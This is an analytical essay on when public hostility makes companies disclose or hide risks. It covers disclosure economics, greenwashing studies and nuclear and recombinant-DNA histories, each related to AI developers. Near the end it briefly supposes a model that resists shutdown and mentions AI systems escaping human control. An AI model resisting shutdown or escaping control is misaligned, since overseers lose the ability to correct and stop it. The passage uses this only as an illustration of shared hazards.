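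## When does hostility make a company say less, and when does it make it say more?

A hostile public will silence AI developers only if admitting a danger hurts them more than hiding it. Economists have studied that comparison since the early 1980s, usually by asking why a firm would ever publish bad news. They began from the surprising result that hiding bad news shouldn't work if audiences are suspicious enough.

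### Why silence should fail

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but may use a vague label, such as "at least six apples". A buyer who reads that label should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number, even when it is low.

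Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer suspects that whatever the salesman leaves out is unfavorable, so concealing it gains nothing.

The same reasoning applies to hazards. Suppose the harm from a company's product is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The company knows the number and wants the public's estimate to be as low as possible. If every company stayed silent, the public would estimate 50 for each. A company with a harm of 30 would then publish proof of it, and so would every other company below 50. The remaining silent companies would average 75, so those between 50 and 75 would publish too. The average among the silent would rise to 87.5, then 93.75, and so on until only a company with a harm of 100 had nothing to gain by speaking. Economists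 call this unraveling.

Unraveling requires strong assumptions. Grossman assumed that disclosure costs nothing and that anyone can check a statement afterward for free. People can check a diamond's weight this way, but not a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer must even be able to check the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know".

The audience must also notice the silence and draw the right conclusion from it. If people ignore missing information and keep assuming an average harm of 50, every company above 50 can safely say nothing. Few people know which test results an AI developer could have published, so many won't notice when one is missing. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favorable ones. A developer that summarizes a 200-page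 safety report in one page can similarly pick the most favorable results.

### Why companies stay silent anyway

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that unraveling stops early if disclosure itself harms the company. Publishing bad news can help competitors or give lawyers material for a lawsuit. For an AI developer, it can also lead to alarming headlines, a summons from a legislative committee or a customer suspending a contract as a precaution.

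Suppose publishing costs a company c, measured in the same points as harm. Companies above some cutoff t stay silent, and the public estimates their harm as the average of t and 100. A company exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way, which gives:

t + c = (t + 100) / 2, so t = 100 − 2c

If c is 10, the cutoff is 80 and the worst 20% of companies stay silent. If c is 30, the cutoff falls to 40 and the worst 60% stay silent. The public then estimates a harm of 70 for every silent company, which is too low for a company with a harm of 95 and too high for one with a harm of 45. The second company still stays silent, because correcting the estimate would gain it 25 points and lose it 30. The public's estimate is right on average, but the public can't tell the dangerous silent companies from the fairly safe ones.

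Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information whose release wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders often can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never looked for one.

The same example shows how much this matters. Suppose publishing is free but only a share q of companies have measured their harm. The cutoff is then:

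t = 100 × (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

If 75% of companies have measured their harm, those that find a harm above 67 stay silent. Half of the silent companies never measured their harm, which averages 50, and the other half are hiding results that average 83, so the public estimates 67 for every silent company. If 96% have measured their harm, the public is more suspicious of silence, and companies that have measured stay silent only if they find a harm above 83.

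This helps explain why a developer might be more open about some risks than others. Developers publish the results of tests for dangerous abilities in their models, so outsiders can reasonably ask why a familiar result is missing when a new model comes out. Outsiders are much less likely to know whether a developer has forecast how many jobs its products will eliminate, so a company that says nothing about jobs can more plausibly claim to have nothing to report.

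### What hostility adds

So far silence has cost a company nothing beyond the public's suspicion. But an employee may leak a withheld result, or a court may order the company to hand it over, and the public may then punish the company for hiding it. Call the expected penalty P, which is the chance that the result comes out multiplied by the damage if it does. The cutoff becomes:

t = 100 − 2(c − P)

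The table shows how different kinds of hostility would change the share of companies that stay silent.

| Public mood | Cost of speaking (c) | Expected penalty for silence (P) | Cutoff (t) | Silent companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 0 | 80 | 20% |
| Angry at companies that admit danger | 30 | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| Equally angry at those that hide it | 30 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Angrier still at those that hide it | 30 | 25 | 90 | 10% |

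Hostility therefore reduces disclosure only if it raises the cost of speaking by more than it raises the expected penalty for silence. The public is much angrier in the third row than in the first, but the same number of companies speak. Every company discloses if P is at least as large as c, and none does if c exceeds P by 50 or more.

The expected penalty, P, depends heavily on the chance of exposure. Suppose a company would lose 100 points if exposed. P is 20 if the chance of exposure is one in five, but only 5 if it is one in twenty. If speaking carries a loss of 30 points, a company facing the lower chance of exposure can stay silent when its harm is above 50. A manager who expects to leave before the truth comes out may ignore the penalty altogether.

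Hostility may also make people care more about the harm itself. Suppose each point of estimated harm now costs a company twice as much in lost sales and new rules, while publishing still costs 30 and silence carries no penalty. Being mistaken for a dangerous company now costs more, so more of the safer companies publish to set themselves apart. The cutoff rises from 40 to 70, and the share of companies that stay silent falls from 60% to 30%.

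Anger at dangerous products can thus encourage disclosure, while anger at anyone who admits to a danger discourages it. A single protest may express both. Nobody has measured c or P for an AI developer, so these numbers only show the direction of each effect. Evidence on how hostility affects disclosure in practice comes mainly from other industries, especially their environmental reporting.

### When activists punish half-truths

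Activists don't always target the company with the worst record. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, one group gave BP a mock award for an advertising campaign that highlighted its renewable energy and left out its major oil exploration efforts. Exxon attracted less attention from activists, even though it had been one of the loudest climate change skeptics for years.

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) builds an economic model around this pattern. It defines greenwash as a form of selective disclosure in which a company publishes good news about its environmental or social record and withholds the bad. It gives the example of an American program in which electric utilities could voluntarily report cuts in greenhouse gases. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported reductions while their actual emissions rose. This was legal because the rules let them report on successful projects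 and leave out their total emissions.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two activities, and each turns out well or badly. The manager might not learn the results in time, and can withhold a result but can't lie about it. If the company publishes one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. If the activist finds a hidden failure, the company suffers a boycott or a damaging campaign. A company that publishes nothing faces no investigation, because it hasn't claimed to be virtuous.

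Without a penalty, a company with one success and one failure always publishes only the success. As the expected penalty grows, such half-truths become rarer, and they disappear once it outweighs the most that a company could gain from one. A company with a mixed record then publishes either both results or neither. Its choice depends on how its reputation compares with a dividing line:

r = 1 / (2 − θ)

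Here r is the publicly known probability that any one activity turns out well, and θ is the probability that the manager has learned a given result. Companies above the line say nothing, and those below it publish everything. If managers learn half of their results in time, companies with a success rate above 67% say nothing. If managers learn 90%, only companies with a success rate above 91% say nothing.

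Activist pressure can make a well-regarded company "clam up", in Lyon and Maxwell's words, while making a company with a poor reputation more open. People already expect the well-regarded company to succeed, so it gains little by announcing a success and loses a lot by admitting a failure. When a company is expected to fail, its successes are valuable news and its failures surprise nobody. A developer known for its caution might therefore be the first to go quiet when critics start attacking half-truths. But many Americans already expect little good from AI companies, which by the same logic gives most developers a reason to disclose more.

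In the model, companies also disclose mixed records in full when outsiders are almost certain that managers know their results, because silence then looks like concealment. But this gives managers a reason not to measure their results. Lyon and Maxwell cited research by Delmas from 2000, which found that many American companies declined to adopt an international standard for environmental management because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. Similarly, an AI developer worried about how a test result would look could decide not to run the test.

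There is some evidence that companies say less after public criticism. According to *Scrutinizing Corporate Sustainability Claims*, companies that campaign groups accused of environmental greenwashing later disclosed less environmental information. Those criticized specifically over climate claims reduced their greenhouse gas emissions. A company can disclose less without being less candid, though. If it withdraws a misleading claim without replacing it, the public may have a more accurate picture.

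Other companies responded to hostility by publishing more. On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon had to tell its shareholders about the accident. Its competitors could have said little, but the major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports, according to a 1992 study by Patten that Lyon and Maxwell recounted. Deegan and colleagues found the same kind of increase after all five major environmental incidents they examined. This fits the model if the accidents brought more scrutiny to whole industries with poor reputations. However, page counts don't distinguish descriptions of dangers from descriptions of clean-up equipment.

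### Playing down success

The political cost hypothesis concerns companies that hide good news. In the late 1970s, the accounting scholars Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman argued that high reported profits invite taxes, regulation and accusations of monopoly, especially for large companies. This gives managers of large companies a reason to choose accounting methods that make profits look smaller. In a 1978 study of companies' submissions on a proposed rule for inflation accounting, they found that larger companies were more likely to favor the rule if it would lower their reported earnings.

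Company size is a crude measure of political exposure, because big companies differ from small ones in many other ways. But the hypothesis is useful for AI, where a developer's commercial success can be closely tied to the public's fears. A model that does the work of ten accountants increases the company's sales and threatens accountants' jobs. A developer that expects a tax on automation has a reason to call the model an assistant, even if its sales staff call it a replacement when they talk to customers.

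Some companies also underreport their environmental progress, which researchers call brownwashing. *Brownwashing*, a University of Michigan summary of research by Lyon, reported that growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate their progress instead. Lyon's explanation was that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely". AI developers are growing fast and need permits for data centers, so by analogy they would be inclined to exaggerate their environmental progress too. The analogy is weaker for dangers that permitting officials have no authority over.

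### What scrutiny and boycotts did

Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, tried to measure half-truths directly. They studied 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007, using data from Trucost, a firm that estimates the environmental damage companies do. For each company, they took the share of its relevant environmental impacts that it reported and subtracted the share of its total environmental damage that the reported impacts caused.

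They illustrated the measure with a railroad that causes 27 kinds of pollution and reports 22 of them, or 81%. If those 22 account for only 51% of the damage, the railroad's score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means that it has mostly reported its milder impacts. A company that reported only a few of its worst impacts would have a negative score.

Companies that did more damage were less selective. Their scores were about 0.10 lower, or 0.44 of a standard deviation, for each standard deviation increase in damage. Marquis and Toffel attribute this to heavy polluters attracting more scrutiny and having more to fear from getting caught. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange were also less selective, averaging −0.106, compared with −0.051 for the others.

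Neither the number of environmental organizations per million people in a company's home country nor the country's civil liberties had an overall effect on selective disclosure. But heavy polluters disclosed less selectively than cleaner companies, and the gap was wider where either measure was higher. This suggests that activists mainly affect the companies they have reason to target, and that a general climate of hostility may have little effect by itself. The study compared companies in different conditions instead of tracking what happened when activists arrived, so other differences between countries could explain part of the pattern.

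The measure also gives a company that discloses nothing a score of zero, the same as one that discloses everything. If scrutiny led a company to replace a misleading report with no report, its score would improve. Marquis and Toffel got nearly identical results when they repeated the analysis without the silent companies, but that check leaves out the companies that scrutiny may have silenced. Their study is good evidence that scrutiny goes with fewer half-truths. It doesn't show that the public learned more, and it is compatible with Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that some companies go silent.

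Boycotts offer a more direct test of hostility because they begin on a known date. They vary widely in how much they threaten a company. In 2001 the Rainbow/PUSH Coalition, a civil rights group, drew press attention when it called for a boycott of Toyota over a racially offensive commercial. The press gave less attention to the American String Teachers Association's 1996 call for a boycott of Burger King over a commercial that made cello players look nerdy.

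McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005. They counted the press releases in which each target advertised its good works, such as charitable donations or environmental programs, and compared each target with a company that wasn't facing a boycott but had a similar size, reputation and number of these releases. The boycotted companies' average rose from 2.42 releases to 3.37, while the comparison group's fell from 2.61 to about 2.41. The boycotted companies issued no more press releases on other subjects than before. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of announcements about good works.

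The boycotted companies talked more, but not necessarily about the complaint. McDonnell and King argued that this appealed to companies because announcing a donation dilutes bad publicity without admitting that the critics have a point. If AI developers respond the same way, one facing protests over job losses would publish more about medical research and scholarships. That could leave the public worse informed if it crowds out warnings the developer would otherwise have given. The study did not measure whether the boycotted companies also said less about their risks.

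Companies with both a high reputation and a long record of advertising their good works made smaller increases, perhaps because they felt protected by what they had already said. McDonnell and King called this buffering. A developer that has spent years presenting itself as responsible might likewise feel less need to respond to its critics.

### How AI developers differ

One difference between AI developers and these companies is that some of what developers say about risk can't be checked. An auditor can check a steelmaker's emissions, and an outside tester with access to a model can repeat many of a developer's safety tests. But nobody can check a statement that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade. Even if the decade passes safely, the true chance could have been 1% or 20%. A developer that sincerely believes the risk is low therefore can't prove that it isn't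 pretending. This makes unraveling much more likely for test results than for forecasts, and a suspicious public can do little to make developers give honest forecasts.

Lyon and Maxwell also assumed that all the facts eventually come out. That is reasonable for an oil spill or a toxic dump. For a catastrophic risk, the facts may come out only when the catastrophe happens, and by then a penalty for silence would be useless. If it never happens, the public may never learn that a company privately thought the risk was high. The expected penalty is therefore small unless internal documents become public for some other reason.

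Companies that pollute want to seem cleaner than they are, so audiences know which way to correct for bias. AI developers have mixed motives, because investors and business customers may welcome the news that a model can replace workers or find weaknesses in software, while voters may dread it. Some critics think developers exaggerate danger to sell their products. If the public can't tell whether a developer wants a risk to look large or small, it can't safely assume the worst when the developer is silent. For the same reason, a developer that publishes a frightening forecast may get less credit for honesty than an oil company would get for admitting to a leak.

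Outsiders also have fewer ways to discover what a developer is hiding. Environmental groups can test a river for pollution without the factory's permission. Researchers can test AI models that are already on sale, but they need the developer's help to examine an unreleased model and usually can't see internal forecasts. Much of the penalty for silence therefore depends on employees, who know what the company has found and could leak it. A developer could lower that penalty by sharing results with fewer employees, but fewer people would then be able to act on them.

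Another difference is that several AI developers face the same hazards. One oil company's safety record reveals only a little about another's pipelines, but if one developer finds that its model resists shutdown, competitors with similar models may well have the same problem. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) analyzes what happens when several parties can inform the same audience. Under some conditions, if concealing information harms the party that conceals it, each party's openness encourages the others to be open. If disclosure is harmful to the party instead, openness by one gives the others less reason to speak, and adding more informed parties can even leave the audience worse off.

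Competitors' reactions could therefore give outsiders a rough idea of whether developers are more afraid of bad headlines or of being caught withholding results. If one developer publishes an alarming result and the others soon publish theirs, they probably fear getting caught more. If the others say nothing, they may fear the headlines more, or they may not have run the test.

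## What did the builders of nuclear power say once they feared the public?

Outsiders can seldom compare what an AI developer says about a risk with what its staff wrote about it at the time, but they sometimes can for nuclear power. Historians have read the minutes and memos of American officials, and a Japanese utility has published an account of why it failed to prepare for disaster. These documents show that people worried about public reaction while deciding what to disclose. They also worried about cost and lawsuits, and sincerely believed that reactors were safe.

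### An accident study that came out worse

In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, so Congress considered adding $500 million of government cover through what became the Price-Anderson Act. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy first asked the AEC how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with a report called WASH-740. In their worst case, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage. They guessed that the yearly chance of a major accident at any one reactor was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The AEC sent the report to Congress, which approved the insurance with little debate.

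J. Samuel Walker describes what happened next in his official history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work. In 1964 Congressman Chet Holifield asked, almost in passing, for an update before the law came up for renewal. Some AEC officials expected milder estimates, since engineers had learned a lot in seven years. The officials steering the update first met on August 5, before anyone had a result. They agreed that it should avoid both "over-pessimism", which could make the public harder to win over, and "under-pessimism", which could look like a whitewash.

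The estimates were worse than in the 1957 study, mainly because reactors had grown. Scientists at Brookhaven modeled a plant at least five times as powerful as the earlier study's and assumed that its core melted, its safeguards failed and its containment building had a large hole. Radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and one estimate put the deaths at 45,000. The scientists soon dropped casualty figures, which they considered too uncertain and sure to provoke an emotional reaction, but they still projected $17 billion of damage.

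Stanley Szawlewicz, who worked in the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor development division, wrote to colleagues that opponents of new plants, "including the coal lobby", would ignore any assurance that a severe accident was not credible. He suggested studying milder accidents instead. David Okrent, a safety adviser on the steering committee, complained that the other members seemed to "secretly hope some other group will supply optimistic probabilities".

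Another group tried. The AEC hired the Planning Research Corporation, which examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation and was 95% certain that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor. That matches a simple calculation. If the true chance were one in 500, the probability of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be:

(1 − 1/500)^1500 ≈ 0.05

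The firm thought the real chance was much lower but didn't have the data to show it. Clifford Beck, the AEC official in charge of the update, also cited expert judgments as low as one in a billion. Nobody could say where between one in 500 and one in a billion the true chance lay. With 45,000 deaths, the higher chance implies 90 expected deaths per reactor per year, and the lower implies one every 22,000 years.

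### Why the AEC withheld it

The AEC also had a reason to want an alarming damage estimate. If the update had assumed that safety systems worked, the projected damage outside the plant would have been so small that Congress might have seen no need for government insurance. The agency therefore needed accidents to look bad enough to justify the insurance but not so bad that people refused to live near reactors.

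Beck proposed a short summary without figures, followed months later by a technical report. Brookhaven's draft said that damage would be no less than in the 1957 study and that "conceivably the damages could be substantially greater", although the scientists had privately told the AEC that the worst consequences would be forty to one hundred times as severe. Industry representatives who saw the drafts wanted the AEC to say even less. A committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested a few bland phrases, and many delegates at an American Nuclear Society meeting urged the AEC to abandon the study.

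One commissioner, John Palfrey, objected to hiding the study. The AEC was considering reactors in cities while insisting that their owners needed government insurance. Palfrey told the other commissioners that they were asking whole cities to live with a risk that was "not small enough for the reactor manufacturers or operators to assume", and that hiding the study would make the agency look even worse. He lost the argument and went along with the decision. On June 18, 1965, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that accidents had become less likely but that their consequences could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had shown.

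The letter was accurate but incomplete. Commissioners probably believed that a catastrophe was very unlikely, so this was more selective disclosure than a false estimate. Their statements about the study itself are harder to excuse. Another commissioner, James Ramey, persuaded editors at the trade journal *Nucleonics* not to mention the study. When David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

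AEC officials wrote at the time that they feared what opponents would do with the update's numbers. That fear explains why they didn't publish the update, and why they showed drafts to industry and denied to a critic that a report existed. The NRC history concludes that scientists were deprived of no vital insight, because the update's main finding was that a big reactor could do more harm than a small one. Weak science might also explain the decision not to publish, though the AEC had published equally uncertain figures in 1957. It doesn't explain why officials showed the drafts to industry or lied to the critic.

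Meanwhile, in the spring of 1965, the AEC reached an unwritten truce with the coal lobby, which had been asking why safe reactors needed government insurance. AEC representatives would stop attacking coal plants over air pollution, and coal interests would stop attacking nuclear power on safety. It is unclear whether the AEC had the update in mind, but the truce made it safer to stay silent about it by quieting the opponent most likely to ask.

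### How the study came out

In *The Nation* in October 1965, Pesonen accused the AEC of suppressing the update. The agency repeated its denial, and the figures stayed hidden for almost eight more years. Congress had already renewed the insurance law by a wide margin, so the concealment worked in the short run.

In the early 1970s the AEC refused to give Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska the updated study but promised him a new one. Then Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue. AEC leaders concluded that they had to release the update, and did so in 1973. Wellock (2021), a historian at the NRC, recounts this in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

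By then the AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to calculate the odds of an accident by tracing how thousands of parts could fail. The AEC's general manager hoped the result would "bury" WASH-740. Ramey feared any estimate of casualties and said, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." The commissioners let Rasmussen proceed with the full study only after he gave them a rough estimate that the chance of a core meltdown with serious health effects was about one in a million. That September he told Congress that WASH-740's worst cases were "far from reality".

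Rasmussen's draft of August 1974 projected limited casualties. But it put the yearly chance of a core-damaging accident at one in 17,000 per reactor, far above the one in a million that regulators were used to. The main dangers were small leaks, human error and single events that disabled several systems at once. The AEC had wanted a study that would calm the public, but this one found real weaknesses. If Ramey had kept the study narrower, regulators might have gone on believing the one-in-a-million figure.

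Exposure probably hurt the Atomic Energy Commission, though nobody can say how much. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 and gave its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The AEC had already lost a major environmental case in 1971, and critics had accused it of stifling one of its own witnesses at safety hearings in 1972. Wellock notes public support for nuclear power eroded throughout the 1970s.

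### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Mechanical faults and operators' mistakes then let the core overheat and partly melt. Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, told reporters that morning that it had recorded no significant radiation outside the plant and expected none. Late that afternoon, the state's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, told them the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe".

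President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It concluded that the company had tried to minimize the accident on the first day despite substantial evidence that it was serious. But it found no systematic cover-up, and it blamed the NRC for exaggerated stories later that week. Much of the bad information came from ignorance, since for four days neither the plant's managers nor the government understood how serious the accident was. On the third day, The Washington Post later recalled, the NRC's chairman compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

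Three Mile Island is therefore weak evidence that fear of the public makes companies understate risks. Metropolitan Edison had a reason to sound calm, but no memo like Szawlewicz's ties its first statements to that fear. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that, before the accident, the company had consistently asserted the plant's overall safety but had also reported difficulties there in weekly press releases. Local news media didn't pursue those reports and often didn't understand them.

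The accident released little radiation but had large effects. The commission expected a negligible effect on physical health and considered mental stress the main harm. Yet well over 100,000 people temporarily left their homes, regulators tightened safety rules, and the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The amplification framework would explain this response by saying that people took the accident as a strong sign that the operators weren't in control. Confused and soothing statements probably strengthened that impression, but a half-melted reactor would have alarmed people even if the company had described it perfectly. American utilities had also nearly stopped ordering reactors before 1979, so the accident doesn't fully explain the industry's decline.

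### The trap of promising complete safety

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. Many critics saw TEPCO's first internal inquiry, in June 2012, as self-justification, so the company set up a reform task force under outside supervision.

In October the task force listed reasons why TEPCO had added no further protection against severe accidents after 2002. One was concern that new measures would increase public anxiety and "add momentum to anti-nuclear movements" (TEPCO, 2012). Others included complacent managers, the risk of lawsuits and a fear that the plants would have to shut down until the work was finished. TEPCO's interim report in December, *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012),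 added that if the company had admitted a need for such measures, it could hardly have kept saying that its plants were completely safe.

After years of promising complete safety, TEPCO could not add a safeguard without suggesting that the plant had been unsafe until then. The company's fear of the public affected its equipment as well as its press releases, and made the hazard worse.

TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) says the company had feared an immediate shutdown if it disclosed its tsunami studies. The plant's design allowed for a wave of up to 5.7 meters. In 2008 staff applied a government panel's view of where large earthquakes could occur and calculated a wave of 15.7 meters. A protective embankment would have cost tens of billions of yen. Managers doubted the calculation and in 2009 asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review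 its assumptions. A working group on countermeasures didn't form until August 2010, seven months before the disaster.

These documents are unusually frank for a company, but they are recollections and diagnoses rather than memos from 2008. TEPCO wrote them after the accident, when it badly needed to regain trust. It said the root cause was its belief that a severe accident was too unlikely to require more protection, and it ranked fear of the public below that.

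### Avoiding the word "meltdown"

For two months after the tsunami, TEPCO described its reactors as having "core damage". On March 14, 2011, it told the authorities that a computer simulation showed damage to between 25% and 55% of the fuel. *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of 'meltdown'* reported that the company's own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the fuel. TEPCO did not announce a meltdown until May 24.

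In its 2013 plan, TEPCO blamed the delay on misperceptions, a lack of inclination to release information promptly, and the time needed to coordinate with other organizations. It had also told a technical committee in Niigata prefecture, where it has another plant, that "meltdown" had no settled definition. TEPCO's June 2016 response to the affair quotes that explanation, which the company by then admitted was wrong. Three lawyers TEPCO appointed to investigate found that its president, Masataka Shimizu, had ordered staff not to use the word. The Taipei Times (2016) reports that an aide gave a vice president the order in a memo during a televised news conference.

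It is unclear whom Shimizu feared. The lawyers thought it highly likely that the government had pressed him, but they found no direct evidence of an order. Someone in the government had been unhappy that TEPCO released a photograph of a wrecked reactor building without warning officials first, The Japan Times (2016) reported. According to AP, Yukio Edano, a senior official during the crisis, denied to reporters that he or the prime minister had made any such request and called the report's timing, a month before an election, suspicious. Officials may have wanted to prevent panic or control the news, and the evidence of concealment is much clearer than the evidence of fear of the public.

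The 2016 inquiry helps separate anger at a hazard from anger that it was hidden. Everyone had known about the meltdowns for five years, so the only news was the order to avoid the word "meltdown". The lawyers found that the delay had broken no law, but TEPCO (2016) still apologized for its former leadership. A TEPCO notice to Niigata residents accepted that people would naturally call the episode a cover-up and that it had betrayed their trust.

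In these cases, accidents led to more regulatory reform than exposed secrecy did. Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency in 2012 because of the accident, well before the order about "meltdown" became public. The accident at Three Mile Island also changed the rules. Exposed secrecy may have contributed to a major reform only in the AEC's case, where it was one grievance among several.

### Cost, lawsuits and overconfidence

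Money explains part of TEPCO's behavior. Managers who doubted the 15.7-meter figure would have hesitated to spend tens of billions of yen on an embankment even if everyone living nearby had supported the company. But TEPCO concluded that waterproofing its battery rooms or preparing backup power might have prevented the worst of the disaster. Those steps would have been far cheaper, so overconfidence explains the failure to take them better than cost does. Managers who were sure that the water wouldn't reach the plant would have seen no need for them.

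Fear of lawsuits is hard to separate from fear of the public, because opponents of nuclear power brought the lawsuits. Electric companies worried that new safety requirements would help the plaintiffs in a case over the license of the Ikata plant, which TEPCO did not own. TEPCO's staff also believed that announcing a new risk would lead regulators and local communities to demand excessive countermeasures and perhaps a long shutdown. Hostility mattered to them because it could become expensive, so it is somewhat misleading to treat cost and public anger as separate explanations for the company's silence.

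Overconfidence explains less in the AEC's case. Officials who trusted their reactors might have published the worst case with a note that it was very unlikely, as they had in 1957. This time they held it back because they expected people to ignore the note. Their confidence may have eased their consciences, since hiding the estimate would seem harmless to someone who was sure the accident would never happen.

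### How far the comparison reaches

Like the AEC, AI developers both promote a technology and assess its dangers. They also face the same difficulty with extreme risks, because a worst case is easy to describe and frightening to read, while its probability is mostly guesswork. The AEC at least had 1,500 reactor-years of data. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems capable of escaping human control, so a developer that published a worst case would have even less evidence of how likely it was.

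TEPCO's trap applies less well to AI developers because they have not spent decades promising complete safety, and several of their leaders have publicly warned of catastrophe. A company that has already called its technology dangerous can add a safeguard without contradicting itself. Developers can also change a model's safeguards in software without most people noticing, whereas a reactor's neighbors can see the walls, pumps and construction crews. A developer could still fall into the trap if it began assuring the public that its models were safe.

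Nuclear power also had a rival outside the industry in coal, whose companies had commercial reasons to ask awkward questions about reactors, at least until the truce. An AI company that asks such questions about a competitor's model may face the same questions about its own.

Niigata's committee asked TEPCO about the meltdown for years, and TEPCO had to keep answering because it wanted to keep operating a plant in the prefecture. Towns that host data centers have similar leverage over AI developers, but they have mostly used it to ask about electricity, water and noise. They could also ask how the models running in those data centers have behaved in tests, though a developer that doesn't want to answer can build in another town.

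## What happened when genetic engineers and food authorities feared public alarm?

The Atomic Energy Commission hid a frightening accident study partly because it expected opponents to use it. In July 1974, a year after that study came out, eleven American biologists publicly warned about their own experiments before anything had gone wrong and before most people had heard of the work. The reaction was so fierce that some of them soon regretted speaking.

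### A warning before any accident

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one species into the DNA of another. They called the result recombinant DNA and usually grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, dates the first alarm to June 1971, when the microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. Berg's laboratory was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and Pollack worried that the virus's genes could end up in a bacterium that lives inside people. Berg was indignant, but he backed away from putting the virus into *E. coli*.

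By 1973 almost any laboratory could do recombinant DNA work. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that scientists kept phoning Berg for materials to carry out what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and that he found they hadn't thought about the dangers. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) therefore asked scientists everywhere, in the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group based its concern on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and gave no probabilities. Laboratories around the world observed the pause.

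Fear of the public may have encouraged this warning. An article in *Science* had pointed out that researchers could face restrictions if the public began to doubt their sense of responsibility. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how to resume the work. The organizers hoped to show that scientists could regulate themselves. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now wanted the pause to end with or without rules. On the last night, lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident. The next morning the conference agreed to resume most experiments under strict containment, with four or five votes against.

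The conference organizers limited the discussion to accidents. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the conference deliberately left out the ethics of engineering plants, animals and people, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses seemed remote. Many outsiders cared mostly about those ethical questions. Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, later told television viewers that the issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place".

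### Cambridge and Congress

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued rules in the summer of 1976 that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. For some of these experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

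That June the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a containment laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had suggested in the press that the university might create an incurable disease or a monster. Residents packed the room, and the hearing ran until one in the morning. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of local people, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

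The board visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. It then recommended rules that largely copied the NIH's, and Cambridge made them law. Scientists who expected ordinary people to panic had reason to reconsider, since the residents on the board had started from headlines about Frankenstein and came to roughly agree with the scientists. But few members of the public will ever hear that much testimony.

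By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. One, by Senator Edward Kennedy, would have set up a national licensing commission with a majority of nonscientists. Berg spent so much time at hearings and public forums that he had little left for research, and he told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". When a television interviewer asked in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, Berg declined to answer. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

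### New evidence or second thoughts?

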